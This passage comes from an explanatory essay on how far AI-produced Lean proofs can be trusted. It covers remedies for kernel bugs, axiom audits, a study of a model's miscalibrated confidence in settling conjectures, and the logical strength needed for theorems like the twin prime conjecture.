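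An axiom audit is a good way to catch proofs that rely on compiled code, because they normally show an extra axiom. Khaitan and colleagues confirmed that their main theorems used only the three standard axioms. However, Rute warned that the command that prints the axioms is ordinary code and may have bugs, so a strict checker should trace the axioms separately.

### Which remedies rest on proof

| Remedy | Main reason to rely on it | Remaining weakness |
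|---|---|---|
| Verified kernel | Proof that the code follows the rules | The proof is incomplete, and another checker has to check it |
| Translation into set theory | Proof that a translation exists | Nobody has built the translator, and it covers only numbers and sets of numbers |
| Axiom audit | Mechanical tracing of what the proof uses | It misses kernel bugs and the strength of the logic |
| Several kernels | Agreement | Shared bugs, and proofs that exploit several bugs at once |
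| Comparing statements | Agreement among models or readers | Errors already present in the original |
| Searching for bugs | Failure to find more | Bugs that nobody has looked for |

A translator for Bresolin and Mamino's theorem would first need a formal version of Carneiro's model in a proof assistant based on set theory. It would then turn Lean proofs into set-theoretic ones that a separate program could check. This would make the code of Lean's kernel much less important, but the proofs would still rely on inaccessible cardinals.

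The last three remedies rest on the same kinds of evidence as new axioms. The agreement of two kernels is like the agreement of theories that support determinacy, and it is informative only to the extent that the kernels could have failed separately. But set theorists can keep testing the same axiom for decades, whereas developers change the kernel. Lean 3's kernel never had a reported soundness bug, but developers introduced several bugs when they extended it for Lean 4, mostly to make it faster. So a clean record for one version is weaker evidence about the next.

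### How well models judge their own chances

Khaitan and colleagues also directly measured a model's confidence in unproved mathematics. On August 12, 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and stated a probability for each. It then worked on them until September 1. After they removed conjectures that someone had already settled and problems that were badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance was 61.7%, but it settled only 9 of the 87, or 10.3%.

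| Stated chance | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The model scored 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every problem 50%. Its probabilities were more useful for ranking problems, since a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time.

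The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence. Because the model picked problems it had rated highly, the list would contain many of its overestimates even if its ratings were right on average. The nine successes were also related, since two ideas accounted for five of them. But neither point plausibly explains the gap between nine successes and the about 54 implied by the stated probabilities.

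It is harder to say how well models judge proofs they have already written. In *TCSAlgBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to prove 398 theorems from recent computer science papers and to state their confidence in each proof. They compared this confidence with the votes of three runs of GPT-5.5, so they measured how well a model predicts another model's verdict. One of the researchers inspected ten accepted proofs and found them all correct, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. The best model had an accepted proof for only 23.6% of the theorems after five runs, each with ten rounds of discussion.

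The two studies measured confidence in solving a conjecture or in a particular proof, but not confidence that a conjecture is true. Scoring a model's confidence in a new axiom would be even harder, because no proof from the accepted axioms will ever show whether the axiom is true.

### What a checked proof supports

An AI that has a checked proof needs confidence that the kernel worked, that the formal statement has the intended meaning, that any compiled code was correct, and that Lean's logic is reliable for statements of that kind, but it does not need well-calibrated confidence in its own reasoning. If each of the four conditions has at most a 1% chance of failing, the AI should be at least 96% confident in the theorem, whether or not the failures are independent.

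How reliable the logic has to be depends on the theorem. Consistency is enough for the Riemann hypothesis, which is equivalent to a universal sentence of arithmetic. For the twin prime conjecture, which says that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes, an AI also needs a soundness principle. Someone who accepts ZFC⁺ as true can get this principle from Bresolin and Mamino's theorem.

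A failed search for a proof supports much less. Kang and Kim prove that any program that searches for proofs and gives up after a computable number of attempts will give up on infinitely many provable statements, however good its guesses are.

Kang and Kim also explain that checking is worthwhile, even though it leaves something unproved, because an AI then doesn't need a separate reason to trust each new argument. Thousands of theorems depend on the same few claims, which people can study and test together. One of those claims is that Lean's logic is consistent, which neither Lean nor ZFC⁺ can prove unless they are inconsistent. An AI that relies on Lean therefore has to accept the consistency of inaccessible cardinals on the same kinds of evidence as set theorists do.
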